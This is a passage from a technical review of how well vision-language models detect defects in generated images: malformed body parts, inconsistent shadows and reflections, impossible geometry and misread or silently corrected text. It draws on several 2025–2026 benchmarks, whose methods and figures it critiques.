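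Deliberate damage was easier to detect than a generator's own mistakes for only some models, which eases one concern about the study's use of repainted images. Flash Lite's recall was 97% on the repainted images and 79% on the others, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 56% and 45%. But Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-397B did worse on the repainted images, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 99% of both.

At least one of the 20 models answered all four questions correctly on 327 of the 475 defective images. No model did so on the other 148, although people found these just as clear.

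Zhang and colleagues also tested three programs built to mark suspicious regions in an image: PAL4VST, LEGION and SIDA. These programs map how suspicious each part of the image is instead of choosing one of the four boxes, so the researchers counted the box with the highest average value as the program's choice. LEGION, the best of the three, chose the correct box for fewer than half of the defective images, which is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

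This procedure always yields a box, so it counted all three programs as wrong on every photograph. Answering "none of these" whenever the value fell below a set minimum might have fixed that, so the failure on photographs is weak evidence about the programs themselves.

### Reporting defects that aren't there

For 93.3% of the photographs, Flash Lite correctly answered that there was no artifact. But when three further questions asked which part, box or description was correct, it chose "none of these" all three times for only 16% of the photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 9% and Gemma 4 31B for 4%.

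All three models scored zero on the 119 originals of the repainted images, because none of them answered "none of these" to all three questions for any image. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all three questions correctly for 96.3% of the photographs, but for only one of the originals (0.8%).

The drop probably has to do with the instructions, which tell the model to choose "none of these" if it judges the image to be a real photograph. A model that recognises photographs can therefore answer correctly on them without examining the hands. The originals are generated, so for those the model has to notice that the hands are fine. Claude's results look very much like those of a model that was recognising photographs.

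However, a model must answer all three questions about an image correctly to pass it, so one that never chose "none of these" for the boxes would score zero even if it answered the other two questions perfectly. Models are also asked which option best shows the most salient artifact, which nudges them towards picking one. And Zhang and colleagues claim only that the originals lack the defect that the repainting introduced, not that they are flawless. Still, people were right about 99% of the originals under the same rules.

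The models that did best on the original images rarely report defects. GLM-4.6V answered all three questions correctly for 85% of the originals but flagged only 2 of the 475 defective images.

The same problem affects the specificity figures in the first table. The yes-or-no question also tells the model to treat a real photograph as free of artifacts, and the researchers used this question on photographs but never on the originals. The 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 may therefore partly reflect how well they recognise photographs. Anyone using a judge to compare generated images needs to know how often it flags sound ones, and the study has no yes-or-no figure for that. If Claude flagged a quarter of sound generated images, its J would fall from 0.48 to 0.23.

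A model might also choose a description by its wording and barely use the image. To check this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the description question without any image for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and added an option stating that there was no image, which was always the correct answer. GPT-5.4 chose it every time. Claude chose it for only 32.1% of the items and otherwise answered as if it had seen a picture. Claude's answers matched the original key for 19.6% of all items, and more than half of those matches were "none of these", so the wording alone doesn't reveal the answers.

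The question's text may still influence the models' answers. Claude chose the same specific defect with and without the image on 18.5% of all items. Zhang and colleagues consider this close to chance, which would be 25% for four options. But without the image, Claude chose a specific defect on at most 58% of items, and on those it repeated its earlier choice at least 32% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because Claude had answered "none of these" for nearly all the photographs when it could see them, which left no specific choice to repeat. The researchers didn't run this check on Gemini or Gemma, the families with the highest recall.

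### Telling generated images from photographs

*Mirage* (Sharma, Garg and Toshniwal, 2025) reports a much more favourable result, but on a different task, judging whether an image is real or fake. The study tested only one VLM, the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, on 5,000 generated images with visible artifacts and 5,000 photographs from COCO. The model recognised 90.1% of the generated images and 99.1% of the photographs.

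They also ran it on Chameleon, another team's collection of generated images that people find hard to tell from photographs. It recognised only 15.5% of the generated images, but still classified 96.9% of the photographs correctly. Sharma and colleagues conclude that VLMs are highly effective when an image has visible artifacts and much less effective when it has none.

Comparing Mirage's generated images with COCO's photos doesn't establish that models notice artifacts, because the two sets also differ in style. Mirage's generated images come from one collection of Midjourney pictures and another of DALL-E 3 pictures. A model could distinguish many of them from COCO's everyday snapshots by their polished look, without noticing any malformed hands.

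Sharma and colleagues also chose the images in a way that favours the model. They told a related model, Qwen-VL, that each image was fake and asked it to list the artifacts. They dropped every image for which it listed fewer than five, then ranked the rest by how well each matched a sentence naming its supposed artifacts, and kept the top 5,000. When they checked 1,000 of these by hand, 99.3% had artifacts. But the check didn't cover defective images that the filter had removed, which would include any whose defects Qwen-VL had missed.

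Results on SALART-VQA give reason to doubt that the high score reflects an ability to detect defects. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of about the same size, flagged only 0.4% of the defective images in SALART-VQA without step-by-step reasoning and 3.8% with it. The test's instructions warn the model not to answer yes merely because an image looks generated, whereas Mirage rewards doing so.

The model did worse on Mirage when it also had to explain its answer and list the artifacts, detecting 67.1% of the generated images there and 5.2% of those in Chameleon. In a manual check of 1,000 samples, its explanations for the images it did detect mostly agreed with human reasoning. One specialised detector, CODE, was much steadier, detecting 81.4% of the generated images in Mirage and 76.8% in Chameleon. It apparently relies on traces that don't depend on visible mistakes.

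### Smaller defects and newer models

Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall falls from near-perfect when defects are less obvious. *Diagnose-to-Generate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,383 images of people, animals, objects and interactions between them. Half of the defects cover less than about 1,224 square pixels, roughly a 35-by-35 square. Gemini flagged 82% of the defective images, and the older GPT-4.1 flagged 41%. When Gemini also had to name the right category of defect, its recall was 50% for human anatomy, 44% for object shape, 38% for animal anatomy and 30% for interactions.

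These figures need some caution. Li and colleagues also report a precision of 0.56 for Gemini. With 1,185 defective images and a recall of 82%, Gemini would have flagged about 1,745 images, more than the whole set contains, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The order of the categories is still plausible, and it suggests that focusing on human hands would overstate how well VLMs find malformed objects and animals.

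Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in April 2026, and nobody seems to have published SALART-VQA results for later models. The closest substitute is *VIEScore2*, in which Du, Ku and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models can locate defects. They laid a 16-by-16 grid over each image and asked the models to list the squares containing a defect. The score is the overlap measure described earlier, counted in squares. If the model and the annotators each mark ten squares and four coincide, they have marked 16 different squares in total, so the score is 4/16, or 0.25.

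| Model | AbHuman | Human Artifact Dataset | SynthScars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.217 | 0.211 | 0.186 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.171 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.146 | 0.142 | 0.196 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.057 | 0.075 | 0.062 |
| VIEScore2, trained for the task | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.234 |

AbHuman and the Human Artifact Dataset contain the errors in human bodies described earlier, while SynthScars is a broader collection of flawed generated images. Every general-purpose model scored below 0.22 on all three. The model that Du and colleagues trained for this task did little better, and on bodies it scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the difficulty must lie in the measure and the labels. In the Human Artifact Dataset, the box for an extra arm surrounds the whole person, so a model that sensibly marked only the arm would get a low score.

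Recent models also do poorly on generated video, which adds motion errors. In *Verus-Insight* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 of at most 0.31, both for planning what to inspect and for finding artifacts.

GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on human bodies is a little surprising, because GPT-5.4 hardly ever reported a defect in SALART-VQA. The newer model may detect more defects, or it may do better when asked for a location than when asked a yes-or-no question. Du and colleagues calculated these scores only on images with a marked defect, so a model could also have raised its score by marking something in every image.

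## Do they notice wrong shadows, missing reflections and impossible geometry?

Detecting wrong shadows, missing reflections and impossible geometry requires comparing parts of an image, and VLMs are much worse at this than people. A viewer can spot an extra finger by looking only at the hand, but a shadow that falls the wrong way can look fine until the viewer compares it with other shadows, the sky or the shading on nearby objects. The most detailed evidence is on shadows. In one careful test, most of the models could identify a shadow's direction but could not judge whether it was correct.

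### Three versions of one photograph

Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, built ShadowBench from an existing collection with two photographs of each scene, one of the empty background and one with an object added. An automatic filter cut the 2,715 scenes to 1,098 by removing those in which the camera, background or light had changed between the two photographs. Three annotators then rejected unusable photographs and badly separated objects, leaving 458 scenes.

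Comparing the two photographs pixel by pixel reveals the shadow, because the ground is darker where the object blocks the light. Within the shadow region, the opacity of the shadow at each pixel is

opacity = 1 − (brightness with the object / brightness without it).

A spot that keeps 60% of its brightness gets an opacity of 0.4. With the object and its shadow as separate layers, the researchers could put three versions of the scene on the same background:

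- The correct version has the object and its own shadow.
- The shadow-removed version has only the object.
- The mirrored version has the object and its shadow flipped together from left to right, while the background and its lighting stay as they were. If the object would float or cut through something in its new place, an annotator moved it slightly.

Most of the mirrored shadows are badly wrong. Flipping changed the shadow's direction by at least 90 degrees in 85.4% of the scenes, and the median change was 153 degrees.

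The models had three tasks. In the reading task, they saw the correct version and chose the direction of the visible shadow. In the inference task, they saw the shadow-removed version and chose the direction in which the shadow would fall. In the validity task, they judged whether a shadow fitted the scene. They either answered yes or no for a single image or chose between the correct and mirrored versions side by side. A red highlight always marked the object in question.

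All scores are balanced accuracies, which means that accuracy is calculated separately for each correct answer and then averaged. A model that always answers "left" therefore gets 50% on a left-or-right question, however many shadows fall to the left. On a yes-or-no question, balanced accuracy is (1 + J) / 2, where J is Youden's J, so 50% corresponds to a J of zero. The human scores come from three master's students, who each answered the same questions for 80 scenes per task.

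| Judge | Reading, left or right | Reading, three directions | Inference, three directions | Validity, yes or no | Validity, two-alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 88.6% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.1% | 81.7% | 46.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.0% | 86.8% | 42.0% | 51.3% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.9% | 85.8% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
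| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 79.1% | 75.8% | 37.5% | 50.8% | 55.2% |
| Average of the open models | 74.7% | 61.2% | 35.6% | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| People | 97.6% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 92.6% | 90.9% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The 19 open models had 2 to 78 billion parameters. The two-alternative average excludes one of them, InternVL3-8B, because its answers didn't follow the required format.

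### Reading a shadow and inferring one

Larger models tended to read shadows better, although InternVL3-78B, the largest, scored only 68.1% when the choice was left or right. Scores fell as the directions became finer. With five directions to choose from, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.8% and people scored 84.7%. When five of the models had to give the direction as an hour on a clock face, the best model gave the exact hour 31% of the time.

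The models do register shadows. When Morita and colleagues redrew the same shadows at different strengths and asked three open models whether the object cast one, the share of "yes" answers rose steadily with the strength. But the models also answered "yes" too often, and Qwen3-VL-8B reported a shadow in 75% of the pictures that had none.

Accuracy fell sharply once the shadow was gone. Gemma 4 26B dropped from 86.6% on three-way reading to 43.8% on inference, with the same question format and options. It answered "right" for 84% of the scenes, so it was correct for 93% of the shadows that fell to the right but only 10% of those that fell to the left. Fourteen of the 19 open models gave the same direction for at least 80% of the scenes. Shuffling the options left the average at 35.6%, so the models weren't just picking the last word in the list.

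Morita and colleagues describe Gemini 3.1 Pro as the only model clearly above chance at inferring shadows. That seems to slightly understate the results of GPT-5, which scored 46.4%, 13 points above chance, and of Gemma 4 26B. A few models have a weak ability to infer shadows, but they score far below humans, who reach 85.7%.

### Judging whether a shadow fits the scene

Every model was close to chance on single images, but the models differed widely in how often they rejected the shadow. GPT-5 judged the shadow consistent in 92% of the images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro judged it inconsistent in 77%. These shares and the balanced accuracies imply that Gemini flagged about 79% of the wrong shadows and 75% of the correct ones, while GPT-5 flagged about 11% and 5%. J, the difference between these two rates, is about 0.05 for both models.

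In the two-alternative test, each pair appeared twice, with the sides swapped. Eleven of the 19 open models chose one side at least 90% of the time. The study's text places every open model within three points of chance, but its results show four that scored slightly higher, led by Gemma 4 12B at 56.0%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly told the pictures apart. It was right in both orders for 45.5% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 was right in both orders for 17.2%.

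Swapping the sides prevents a model from raising its score by always choosing the same one. The constant answers show only that the models' written answers are almost useless. Morita and colleagues take them as evidence that the models have no hidden sensitivity to direction, but a model that always writes "B" might still give "B" a higher probability when "B" is correct.

The models did far better when the shadow was removed than when it was mirrored. The open models averaged 79.9% when comparing the correct version with the shadowless one, and 51.4% when comparing it with the mirrored one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 93.3% on the shadowless comparison. Some of this gain may come from choosing whichever picture looks more complete, but the models evidently associate objects on the ground with shadows. They mostly can't distinguish a shadow that points the right way from one that doesn't.

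The mirroring also moves the object and reverses its shading and any lettering on it. These extra clues should make the mirrored picture easier to spot, so they can't explain why the models failed, though they may have helped the people. To isolate the shadow, the researchers also made pictures in which they rotated only the shadow. The open models averaged 64.0% on these pictures. But a rotated shadow often has a shape that the object could not cast, or is partly hidden behind the object, so a model can reject it without considering the light.

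The models did worse as the researchers removed more of these clues. On 112 pairs with clean compositing and a shadow of roughly the original size, their average fell to 57.1%. In another version, an image editor redrew the rotated shadow in a more natural shape without seeing the rest of the scene. The models averaged 52.3% on the 98 results without visible flaws. People scored 94.4% on the curated rotations. So the models notice a badly made shadow more readily than a well-made one that points the wrong way.

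### How well people do on harder shadows

The human scores in ShadowBench are for large errors on a highlighted object, and people are much worse at detecting small ones. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019), in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, showed 102 people computer-generated city scenes and pointed out a lamppost in each. In half of the scenes, the lamppost's shadow came from a version with the light in a different place. People accepted 75% of the consistent shadows but rejected only 46% of the inconsistent ones, which gives a J of 0.21. Across seven experiments on shadows and reflections, people detected larger errors more often, but their detection remained poor overall.

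Nightingale and colleagues describe earlier work in which people were nearly always right when shadows ran in opposite directions, but close to chance when the light had moved only slightly. A model that misses a slightly wrong shadow may be no worse than most viewers, and for many purposes such a shadow hardly counts as a visible artifact. Failures on ShadowBench are more serious because most of its wrong shadows are obvious to people.

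### Why step-by-step reasoning did not help

Morita and colleagues tried two instructions on the open models. The general one told the model to reason step by step, and the specific one also named the clues to use, such as neighbouring shadows, the sky and the lighting. Average inference accuracy rose by 0.4 points with either instruction. In the two-alternative test it fell by 1.0 point with the general instruction and 0.4 with the specific one. Some models' scores on individual tasks changed a lot in both directions, including a 19-point drop for Qwen3-VL-30B on the yes-or-no question, but no model became competent.

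The researchers conclude that the models lack knowledge about light, which no amount of reasoning can supply. The results fit that explanation, but many of these models can read the direction of a shadow, and the rule that sunlight casts neighbouring shadows in roughly the same direction is simple enough to put in a prompt. A model that found and read a neighbouring shadow could often work out the answer. The models may fail because many scenes have no usable neighbouring shadow, or because they don't find the relevant shadow when no red highlight marks it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from missing knowledge. It also didn't cover GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it provides little evidence about models with extensive training in reasoning.

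### What an image editor knows about the light

Image editors turned out to be much better at placing shadows. Morita and colleagues let each open VLM consult one of them, FLUX.1 Kontext:

1. The VLM sees the scene without the object's shadow and writes an instruction to add one, without saying which way it should fall.
2. The editor draws the shadow.
3. The VLM reads the direction of the new shadow and gives that as its answer.

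Average inference accuracy rose from 35.6% to 58.9%, and all 19 models improved. Gemma 4 31B rose from 42.0% to 79.7%. Three annotators who didn't know the correct answers found that the shadow in the editor's pictures fell in the correct direction in 85.9% of scenes. People were about as accurate when they inferred the missing shadows themselves.

A control shows that the gain comes from the editor's choice of direction. When the researchers inserted a shadow at a random angle, ten of the VLMs scored 30.7% against the true direction, which is about chance. They scored 67.9% with a shadow in the true direction and 65.0% with the editor's shadow. The editor's shadow was therefore nearly as useful as a correct one, and the remaining errors come mostly from the VLMs misreading the shadows.

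The same approach raised the open models' average on the two-alternative validity test from 51.4% to 73.5%. The editor drew the shadow that the scene implied, and the VLM chose the candidate that matched it. Gemma 4 31B reached 89.6%, close to the human score of 90.9%, while two of the smallest models stayed at 50%.

This gain is less certain than the one on inference. If the editor worked on the shadow-removed version, as it did in the inference task, its picture shows the object in its original position and orientation. The correct candidate shares both and the mirrored one usually shares neither, so a VLM could find the match by comparing the objects and ignoring the shadows. The random-shadow control would reveal this, but the researchers report it only for inference.

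The editor could also repair wrong shadows. When given a mirrored version and told to make the shadow consistent with the lighting, it produced a shadow in the correct direction in 83.2% of scenes. Morita and colleagues regard this as the same judgement that the VLMs fail to make. However, the instruction already implied that something was wrong. An editor that redrew every shadow in the most likely direction would do just as well without checking whether the original was wrong.

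### Is judging easier than generating?

The evidence suggests that models are worse at recognising a mistake in the direction of a cast shadow than at avoiding one, although people often find recognising mistakes easier. Morita and colleagues tried three more editors and used Gemma 4 31B to read the results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 79.0%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the missing direction correctly 50.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 73.4%, compared with 46.4% for GPT-5. The task itself does not make judging harder, since people were slightly better at judging shadows than at inferring them.

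The researchers explain the result by saying that a model trained to produce realistic pictures has to learn where shadows fall, whereas a model trained to write about pictures can do well without learning this. This is plausible, but the experiment compares separate products that differ in data, size and design. The researchers didn't train one model both ways or ask an editor to judge. The result also covers only one physical relation, so it doesn't show that generators know more than judges about hands, text or even reflections.

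The editor also had an easy job, because it added only one shadow to a real photograph whose lighting was otherwise correct. A generator that makes a whole picture has to keep all the shadows consistent with each other.

The same editor looks less capable on a wider range of edits. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) uses 900 editing tasks on natural images to test whether the side effects of an edit are right. For example, removing a chair should also remove its shadow, and moving a hot-air balloon above a lake should also move its reflection. The tasks cover eight kinds of effect, including refraction, deformation, support, and changes of weather or material.

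For each task, annotators marked the regions where the physical effect should be visible. GPT-5 wrote four or five yes-or-no questions about these regions, and reviewers checked them. A VLM judge then answered the questions from a crop of the edited picture. Pu and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5 and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each column below gives the share of questions for which the judge's answer matched the one expected for a correct edit.

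| Editor | Shadows, GPT-5 as judge | Shadows, Qwen as judge | Reflections, GPT-5 as judge | Reflections, Qwen as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 63.0% | 55.0% | 68.1% | 54.3% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 60.5% | 52.5% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 63.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 49.1% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 55.0% | 48.4% | 57.5% | 43.8% |

The editors could improve a lot, but it is hard to say how much because the judges disagree. Qwen scores the same images 7 to 10 points lower than GPT-5 does on shadows and about 14 points lower on reflections. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores agreed better with people's choices between edited images. But the people had to choose the image that more closely matched the instruction, so their choices don't establish which judge is better at recognising physical errors.

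These scores may still be more reliable than GPT-5's 54.1% in ShadowBench suggests, because of how the questions are worded. One sample question asks whether a lamp's shadow falls towards the lower right, as it should with light from the top left. Answering it only requires reading a shadow, which GPT-5 does well. The harder part, deciding where the shadow should fall, was already done when GPT-5 wrote the question and a person reviewed it. Without such a question, a judge examining a new generated image has to decide this itself.

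### Ten violations built in a renderer

If released models can't detect wrong shadows, training might teach them to. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, tested this with Mitsuba 3, a program that computes how light travels through a three-dimensional scene. They made 500 simple indoor scenes with objects such as cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each scene has one sound image and ten images with a deliberate violation:

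- Four violations involve shadows: one in the wrong direction, one that doesn't match the shading on its object, a missing cast shadow, and a missing contact shadow, the dark line where an object touches the ground.
- Three involve reflections, which can be missing, at the wrong angle or of the wrong object.
- The others are a highlight in the wrong place, a floating object, and an object that is visible in front of something that should hide it.

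The researchers fine-tuned three open VLMs on 300 of the scenes and their labels. The models had to name the violation or call the image clean, draw a box around the affected region and explain the problem. The main score is category macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the 11 possible labels, counting each label equally.

Before this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, could not tell violations from clean images. It flagged 97% of the violations and 98% of the clean images, and its macro-F1 was 1.2%. After training, it flagged 99.6% of the violations and about 14% of the clean images in new scenes, with a macro-F1 of 64.0%. InternVL3.5-8B reached 66.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 67.8%. Three people who did the same task reached 82.0%.

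The fine-tuned models look fairly good on these results, but less so when the violations are produced by a method they weren't trained on. A program can make a shadow point in the wrong direction, for example, by changing the geometry of the lighting or by copying a shadow from a version of the scene with the light elsewhere. Esfahani and colleagues trained the models on one method for each violation and held back another for testing.

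| Test images | Macro-F1 for categories | Macro-F1 for clean or violated | Overlap of boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New scenes, same construction | 64.0% | 94.8% | 60.5% |
| New shapes, materials and lighting, same construction | 52.4% | 86.7% | 50.6% |
| Familiar appearance, new construction | 40.8% | 77.9% | 41.7% |

A change of construction reduced LLaVA's performance about twice as much as a change of appearance. If the model had learned that shadows must agree with the light, the method used to make them disagree shouldn't matter much. The large drop suggests that it had partly learned the traces a particular method leaves. The researchers say that removing a shadow can leave a smooth patch or a bright rim, and that copying one into an image can leave a visible edge or a slight change of colour. The pattern was similar for ShadowBench's rotated shadows, where the models did best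 when the manipulation left other clues.

Another possibility is that the new methods produce less visible violations. Esfahani and colleagues tried to prevent this by matching the size of the affected regions and the strength of the effects, but they tested people only on the standard images, so nobody knows how much human scores would have fallen. They also report the comparison only for LLaVA, the oldest of the three models.

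In an earlier trial, the same model correctly labelled 99% of the floating objects and 98% of the missing contact shadows, but only 39% of the missing reflections, 12% of the shadows in the wrong direction and none of the impossible overlaps. A missing contact shadow is quite subtle, so the bright rims may partly explain the high score.

The model may have recognized that these images were flawed and still scored low, because naming the wrong violation also counts as an error. Esfahani and colleagues say that it mistook impossible overlaps for floating objects, but that can't be the main explanation. Its F1 for floating objects was 0.997, and 150 such mistakes would have made it much lower.

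Training on the renderer's images carried over poorly to edited photographs. On PICABench, LLaVA's boxes overlapped with the annotated regions by 22.7%, and it answered 38.6% of the questions correctly. Further training on 20,000 edited images from a related collection raised these figures to 34.8% and 49.1%. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so 49.1% is no better than guessing if the score counts only the yes or no.

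### Objects that cannot fit the same room

Two views of a room allow a stricter test of geometry than one, because a single picture often leaves some doubt about the room's shape. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) took three rendered views of each indoor scene and replaced an object in the second view with the same object as it appears in the third. A chair, for example, may then look turned relative to the rest of the room, although only the camera should have moved. Models and people saw the first view, with a letter on each object, and the altered second view. They had to name the object that didn't fit.

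People answered correctly on 84.8% of the 615 pairs. The best model, GPT-5, was correct on 34.2%, compared with 7.9% for random choice. More reasoning didn't help here either. GPT-5 scored 34.2% at its low reasoning setting, 31.4% at medium and 30.2% at high.

Even these scores overstate how well some of the models detect changes. When the researchers left the second view unchanged, Qwen3-VL 8B still named the designated object 22.0% of the time, compared with only 27.6% on the altered pairs. GPT-5 did so in 13.7% of the unchanged pairs, so about 20 points of its score do seem to come from actual detection.

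The models were probably not responding to ordinary editing traces. In another control, Khangaonkar and colleagues erased the object and pasted it back as it was, and the models did no better than on unchanged pairs. The traces helped only when they were large, with GPT-5's accuracy rising to 48.0% as the researchers widened the repainted area around the object.

This test shows a large gap between models and people on geometry that people find fairly easy. It doesn't show how often a current judge would miss a crooked corridor, because its models date from 2025 and its task is closer to keeping a room consistent throughout a video than to judging a single picture.

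### Errors that generators make on their own

Researchers built the violations in ShadowBench, the renderer benchmark and the two-view test on purpose, like the repainted body parts in SALART-VQA. A generator's own mistakes may look different. A generator might soften a wrong shadow, split it in two or merge it with a dark carpet, and the same picture may have other defects that show something is wrong. Well-labeled examples of generators' own mistakes are scarce, even in X-AIGD.

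VLMs score better in tests on real generator output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 18,000 questions for *Evaluating the Evaluators*, covering nearly 10,000 images from 22 generators and more than 3,000 real images. One group of questions covers geometry, sensory details, knowledge of the world and whether an image is real. Gemini 3 Pro answered 84.4% of this group correctly, compared with 72.9% for the best of five human experts.

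Much of that lead comes from telling real images from generated ones rather than from finding defects. On the real-or-generated questions, Gemini scored 84.0% and the best expert 68.2%. On a separate set about defects introduced by the generator, Gemini scored 65.9% and the best expert 67.6%, while the small open model MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat both with 76.5%. Random guessing would give 28.5%. As in SALART-VQA, the answer options may also help by indicating where to look.

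Zhao and colleagues recorded two answers to each question, one for what the picture shows and one for what the prompt was meant to produce. The models never saw the prompt. The 23 models were on average 10.4 points less accurate when the two answers differed, and in 88.6% of the errors on those questions, the model chose the answer that matched what the prompt was meant to produce. These pictures may also be harder for other reasons, but the pattern suggests that VLMs often report what a scene would normally contain rather than what the picture shows.

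## Do they notice garbled text?

VLMs detect many of the spelling mistakes in generated images, but they are much less reliable at detecting misshapen letters. A VLM judge usually checks text by transcribing it and comparing the transcription with the words in the prompt. If the judge transcribes the expected word instead of the one in the image, the comparison misses the mistake.

### How a mistake disappears

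Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, give the example of a model that sees the misspelling "prbolem" and returns "problem". Suppose a generator had drawn that misspelling on a sign. A common score for text in generated images is

score = 1 − (edit distance / length of the intended text).

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other.

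| Intended word | Drawn word | Transcription | Edit distance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| problem | prbolem | prbolem | 2 | 0.71 |
| problem | prbolem | problem | 0 | 1.00 |
| problem | problem, with a malformed b | problem | 0 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the model silently corrected the spelling. In the third, the spelling is correct but part of the b is missing, which an ordinary transcription cannot record. The score would fall only if the defect made the model mistake the b for another letter.

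Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TextPecker* that text-recognition programs and VLMs also tend to skip badly blurred or distorted text. The score still drops if the skipped text is a requested word, but a defect such as an unwanted scrawl in the background goes undetected.

Some versions of the score penalize even fewer errors. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) describes the one released with Flow-GRPO, a widely used method for training generators on a reward. This version ignores capitalization and spaces, and it gives the maximum score if the intended text appears anywhere in the transcription, so garbled words before or after that text don't lower the score. Training raised the average score on 200 test prompts from 0.54 to 0.92. The share of images in which a text-recognition program read exactly the intended text rose from 19% to 64%.

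### How often models correct what they read

Lee and colleagues measured silent correction on 1,455 pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page in one of three ways, and printed the result cleanly:

- Scrambling shuffles the inner letters of a word, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". They didn't use this for Chinese.
- Random substitution replaces every character, giving something like "xkpmewqi".
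- Visual substitution uses similar-looking characters, as in "stsndord".

The test covered eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialised in reading documents, and two traditional text-recognition programs, Tesseract and docTR. The general-purpose models were asked only to extract all the text. The table shows results for scrambled English words. The last column is the product of the other two.

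| System | Scrambled words read wrongly | Errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 4.0% | 8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

Lee and colleagues describe the middle column as the share of all altered words that a model rewrote. That can't be right, because Qwen3.5-4B got only 3% of the scrambled words wrong. The models do sometimes silently correct altered words, which the traditional programs never did, but they transcribed most of them as written.

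Models corrected garbled text more often when they had to read a single word. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what it was. The model restored the original for 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of the visually altered ones. It never restored a randomly replaced word, because a string like "xkpmewqi" gives no clue that the original was "standard".

The model was most prone to restoring short words. It restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. The researchers describe a clean cutoff at eight letters, but these percentages are based on only 20 restored words, so the exact point is uncertain.

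Lee and colleagues also compared the model's internal representation of each page with and without the alteration. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the alteration had changed the representation least. In several of its layers, the model gave the altered part of the image more attention than it gave the original word, so it did not simply skip the altered words. They conclude that the model detects the change and corrects it anyway. However, attention shows only where a model takes information from, not how it uses that information.

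Telling the models to expect typos and not to fix them reduced the increase in word error rate caused by scrambling from 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-4B, and from 1.5 to 1.0 for Qwen3.5-4B. But both models then made slightly more mistakes on clean pages. Switching on step-by-step reasoning helped little, because neither model produced any real reasoning for this task. A larger model did not guarantee accuracy either, as scrambling hurt the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL more than the 2-billion one.

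The alterations also caused mistakes elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.4% of words on clean pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words on pages with scrambled words. A judge with this problem could miss a misspelling and then report a mistake in a correct word.

Correction is probably more common with generated posters and signs than with these pages. Posters and signs often contain a few short, familiar words, and the prompt may have already given the judge the intended text. Their letters can also be malformed, whereas Lee and colleagues printed only well-formed characters.

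### When the letter itself is damaged

Blurred and hidden letters cause a related problem, in which the model fills in missing letters instead of overriding ones it can see. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Seeing is Believing?*, using receipts, identity cards and similar documents with some characters blurred or covered. If a mark covers the "ti" in "beautiful", the correct transcription leaves those letters out, even though they are easy to guess.

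They trace the problem to training. Models see few labelled examples of damaged text, and their reading exercises usually use legible text. They therefore learn to produce a likely word and rarely practise leaving a gap. Training on damaged text with a reward for leaving out unreadable characters raised the score on unclear characters to 61 out of 100, compared with 36 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored even lower on clear characters, at 23, so something besides damage, perhaps the required answer format, must have lowered its results.

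Models also repair malformed characters when asked to find them. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, asked models to detect invalid characters in handwritten Chinese. The most common failure was replacing the invalid character with the nearest real one. Other models tried to mark errors but flagged many characters that were merely hard to read.

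### TextPecker's labels

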